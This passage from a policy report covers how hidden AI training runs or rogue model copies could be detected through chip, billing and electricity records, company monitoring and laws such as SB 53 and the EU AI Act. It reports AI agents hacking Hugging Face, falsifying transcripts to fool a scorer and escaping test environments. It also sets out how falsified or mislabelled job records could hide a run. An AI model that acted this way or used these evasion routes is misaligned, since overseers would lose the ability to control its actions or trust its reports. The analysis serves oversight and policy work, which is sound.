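Chips are so scarce and expensive that a large training run on a hidden cluster would probably be noticed. The run described at the start of the report (10,000 chips for 17 days) would cost about $12 million at $3 per chip-hour, which is within the range of rental prices that Palisade's researchers cited. A high-end chip with its share of the server and cooling uses about 1.3 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. Other researchers also need the chips, and they tend to complain when their jobs wait longer than usual.

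It is much weaker for small runs, such as the modest retraining run from the same example, which takes 17 chip-days and would cost about $1,200. The size of the cluster matters too. A thousand busy chips would be half of a 2,000-chip university cluster, and its other users would notice within hours. On a site with 100,000 chips, they would be only 1%, which is less than operators can lose to faults and restarts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and reported that useful training took up just over 90% of the time.

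False records weaken the objection further, but they can't free up busy chips or undo their electricity use. A job list that omits a thousand busy chips won't match the electricity meter, the bill or the length of the queue. The cloud company's separate records help because a system that controls the customer's logs doesn't automatically control the cloud company's.

A job recorded with a false description is harder to catch than one left out of the records, because the bill and the meter readings will still match what was recorded. To catch it, someone has to examine the work itself or ask the person who supposedly requested it.

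A manager who compares the bill with the job records once a month gets ten chances to catch a ten-month run, but a ten-day run may finish before the first comparison.

### What OpenAI has monitored since the summer

Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its leading models and on its biggest reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as Sol. For the stronger Astra models, it requires monitoring of all use that involves tools.

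The system's detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the work.

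An hour would have been fast enough to make a difference in July, when the break-in at Hugging Face took almost 13 hours to spread. But OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

By November OpenAI had gone further, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It said its monitors track all activity by its most capable research models, and that a system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The output also stops if Control Room itself becomes unavailable. That is a sensible default, because a failure of the control system then interrupts research instead of leaving models to run without it.

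There is some evidence that OpenAI acts on its alerts. Its monitors detected a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In its September account of Astra's development, OpenAI also said it had held back certain larger training runs for longer than the two-week pause that followed the July incident. In October, outside testers reported gaps in the company's internal monitoring (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026).

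"All activity" presumably means all activity by models that the company knows are running. The claim therefore depends on the company's list of running models being complete, and a rogue deployment might not be on it. Records of chip use can be used to check the list, because every running copy of a model needs chips.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, recommend that developers have tools that can detect AI agents "egregiously misusing compute", for example by starting an unauthorised training run or spending a great deal of computing power on ways to defeat oversight. The tools should still work if an agent tries to undermine them, unless the developer has strong evidence that it can trust the agent. These non-binding recommendations came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

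Nearly everything the public knows about this monitoring comes from the companies that do it. Anthropic has started giving outsiders, called embedded evaluators, access similar to an employee's. They could check a developer's claims against its records, which the electricity supplier and the cloud company can't do from outside.

### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Developers often use a model internally well before releasing it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release. According to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), which sets out the arguments on both sides, it was still an open question in May 2026 whether the EU's AI Act covers this period of internal use.

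The EU's AI Act applies to companies that put an AI system "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for one's own use. It also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to companies elsewhere if people in the EU use their systems' output. A court could find that this last rule covers an American developer's internal agent when it writes code for a product that people in the EU use.

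The act, however, exempts systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Using a model to improve the next model looks a lot like research and development. But "sole purpose" is narrow, and many internal models also write commercial code or later go on sale.

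According to one of the act's recitals, which explain its articles, the duties for general-purpose models don't apply to purely internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. An internal research agent could be exempt or not, depending on how essential its work is to the models the company sells.

The EU's code of practice for such models lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, so a company that follows the code has to consider this ability. But the AI Act might not apply at all to a model that never leaves the company.

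The uncertainty extends beyond Europe. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts from the US and the EU. In most of them, a court could read "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release. The paper also describes rules in other dangerous industries, including novel pesticides and biological agents, on who may handle the material inside an organisation. For AI, it recommends that each company create a board to oversee internal use and share safety information about its most advanced systems with government agencies before using them internally.

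### California's law on internal use and incidents

California's rules are more explicit. Senate Bill 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have heavier duties.

These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from their own internal use of a model. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that internal risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The statute, reproduced by CounselStack, makes these summaries confidential, so the public will learn little from them, but officials can see what a company reports about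 models that nobody outside it has used.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) explains. The report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. From January 2027, the office must publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

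Whether the law would reveal a hidden system depends largely on how it defines an incident. Most of the categories require that somebody has already been harmed. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control, for instance, count only if they result in death or injury. A system that quietly improved itself on a neglected cluster would hurt nobody until very late, so it would not fall under those categories before then.

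One category does fit this period. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit. That exclusion is awkward to apply to the July agents at OpenAI, which falsified transcripts during a test of hacking, not deception. They were also trying to fool an automated scorer, and whether that raised catastrophic risk "materially" is a matter of judgement.

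Under the law, a company can also only report what it has noticed and recognised as an incident. The law's duties apply to developers, so a university or cloud company whose chips a stolen copy is using doesn't have to report anything unless it is also a frontier developer.

In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could name only two companies publicly known to be covered, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large developer. The number has probably grown since. Greenblatt estimates that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took more than 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, more than three times the threshold.

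On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the summer's hacking. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit alleges the company lacked proper safeguards and stonewalled state investigations. EconoTimes reports at least 80 alleged escapes from test environments. The suit also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The state wants a court order requiring safeguards, which would be legally binding, unlike the company's own promises.

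### The 2024 red line

In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, met in Beijing and proposed limits that AI should never cross. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This limit is closer to Yudkowsky's third link than either law is, because it directly concerns self-improvement and applies whether or not harm results.

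It has no legal force, and its terms are vague. Clymer and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful human approval. A researcher might approve each training run, or a month-long project in which agents start hundreds of runs. The words "be able to" also make the standard stricter than it looks, because a system fails it by having the ability, even if it has never used it. By May 2026, some open-weight models had already failed that standard in Palisade's copying tests.

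Clymer and colleagues suggest a more practical threshold. A company should have their proposed safeguards against compute misuse in place by the time giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than dismissing half of its engineers and researchers. METR's October estimates imply that Anthropic's progress would slow by about 40% without AI. Nobody knows exactly how much losing half of those staff would slow it, but Anthropic may already have been near this threshold.

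They also noted in April 2025 that the American and British government institutes for AI testing had no way to track the models companies used internally. SB 53's summaries and Anthropic's embedded evaluators have since improved visibility into internal use, but only at some companies and mostly through information those companies choose to provide.

### Tracking every chip

Yudkowsky's own proposal was much stricter. In an essay for *Time* magazine on 29 March 2023, the day before the podcast appeared, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and the closure of all large GPU clusters. He said governments should "track all GPUs sold", cap the compute anyone may use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improve. He wanted no exceptions for armies, and argued that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

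The proposal follows from his premises. If a system becomes dangerous as soon as it can reach a neglected cluster, then every cluster matters, and a rule that applies only to leading developers leaves out the machines the system would use.

Enforcement is the main difficulty. Companies have already sold millions of AI chips, and a sales register would miss those that had changed hands and wouldn't show what any chip was running. New chips are easier to track, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced ones. But only pressure or force could stop a country that refused to join the agreement, and a threat to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres might start the kind of catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent.

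### Limits on unmonitored clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned these ideas into a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would require countries to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are high-end Nvidia chips from 2022. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those above 10²².

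At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. By Karnofsky's figures, the same chips could run about 64 copies of a human-level system. The limit would therefore greatly restrict a hidden system, unless it found a method as efficient as the one Byrnes expects. MIRI's draft concedes that new methods could make its limits ineffective, and that governments did not yet have the political will to adopt those limits.

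The limit would affect few private individuals, since 16 such chips cost several hundred thousand dollars, but it would affect universities and small companies, and inspectors would learn a good deal about their research. A more serious objection is that the agreement would concentrate power. Whoever ran the monitored sites would control most of the world's AI computing, and a government could use its inspectors to watch or obstruct its opponents. The proposal tries to limit this by having the US and China lead a coalition in which neither has to trust the other. This would give the two countries some protection from each other, but would do less to protect everyone else from them.

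The agreement does largely answer Karnofsky's worry about idle hardware, because it would monitor the spare chips as well as the busy ones.

### Checking what chips compute

A register shows where chips are, but limits on training also require some way to check what they do. Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed one in 2023. It has three parts:

1. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the weights in its memory.
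2. The developer keeps enough information about every training run to show how those weights came about.
3. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer to account for each fingerprint. They could repeat a small part of the declared training run to see whether it gives the same result. The developer could no longer rely on a false description, because its account would have to match the weights the chips actually held.

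Random sampling makes inspections more practical. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are doing undeclared training, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 100 chips are involved, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

The method is for training, so it reveals little about a system that only runs copies of itself or rewrites its tools. It also depends on chip features and secure inspection procedures that needed further research when Shavit wrote.

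Privacy is the usual objection, since weights are a developer's most valuable secret and training data may include customers' files. Inspectors can compare the fingerprints without seeing the weights, but repeating part of a run requires the actual data on a machine that both sides trust. OpenAI's 20% overhead is for a different kind of monitoring, but it suggests that close inspection also takes substantial resources, even when a company inspects itself.

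### A wait before the next model helps

The proposal with the most support from inside the industry covers the developer's own research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced AI development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it to help build the next one.

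Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A delay gives people time to find faults before a model is involved in training its successor. If evaluators had a 5% chance each week of discovering a serious fault, they would have about a 10% chance of finding it within 14 days and a 36% chance within 60. But the rule only restrains a developer that obeys it, and it would do nothing about a copy of the model that had already reached somebody else's machines.

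Critics mostly argue that the wait is too short. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it using a recent takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best AI system already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. According to the model, gaining that much time would require a much longer wait or additional measures. The result depends on the model's assumptions about how much each new system speeds up research.

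The philosopher and mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the driver should stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

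Amodei thinks that stopping AI development completely is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

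In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) doubted that the AI industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow while preparing to sell shares to the public. A speed limit could help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei partly addressed this in his November outline by asking for legislation and outside evaluators, but the only waiting period in force is one that Anthropic wrote for itself and can change.
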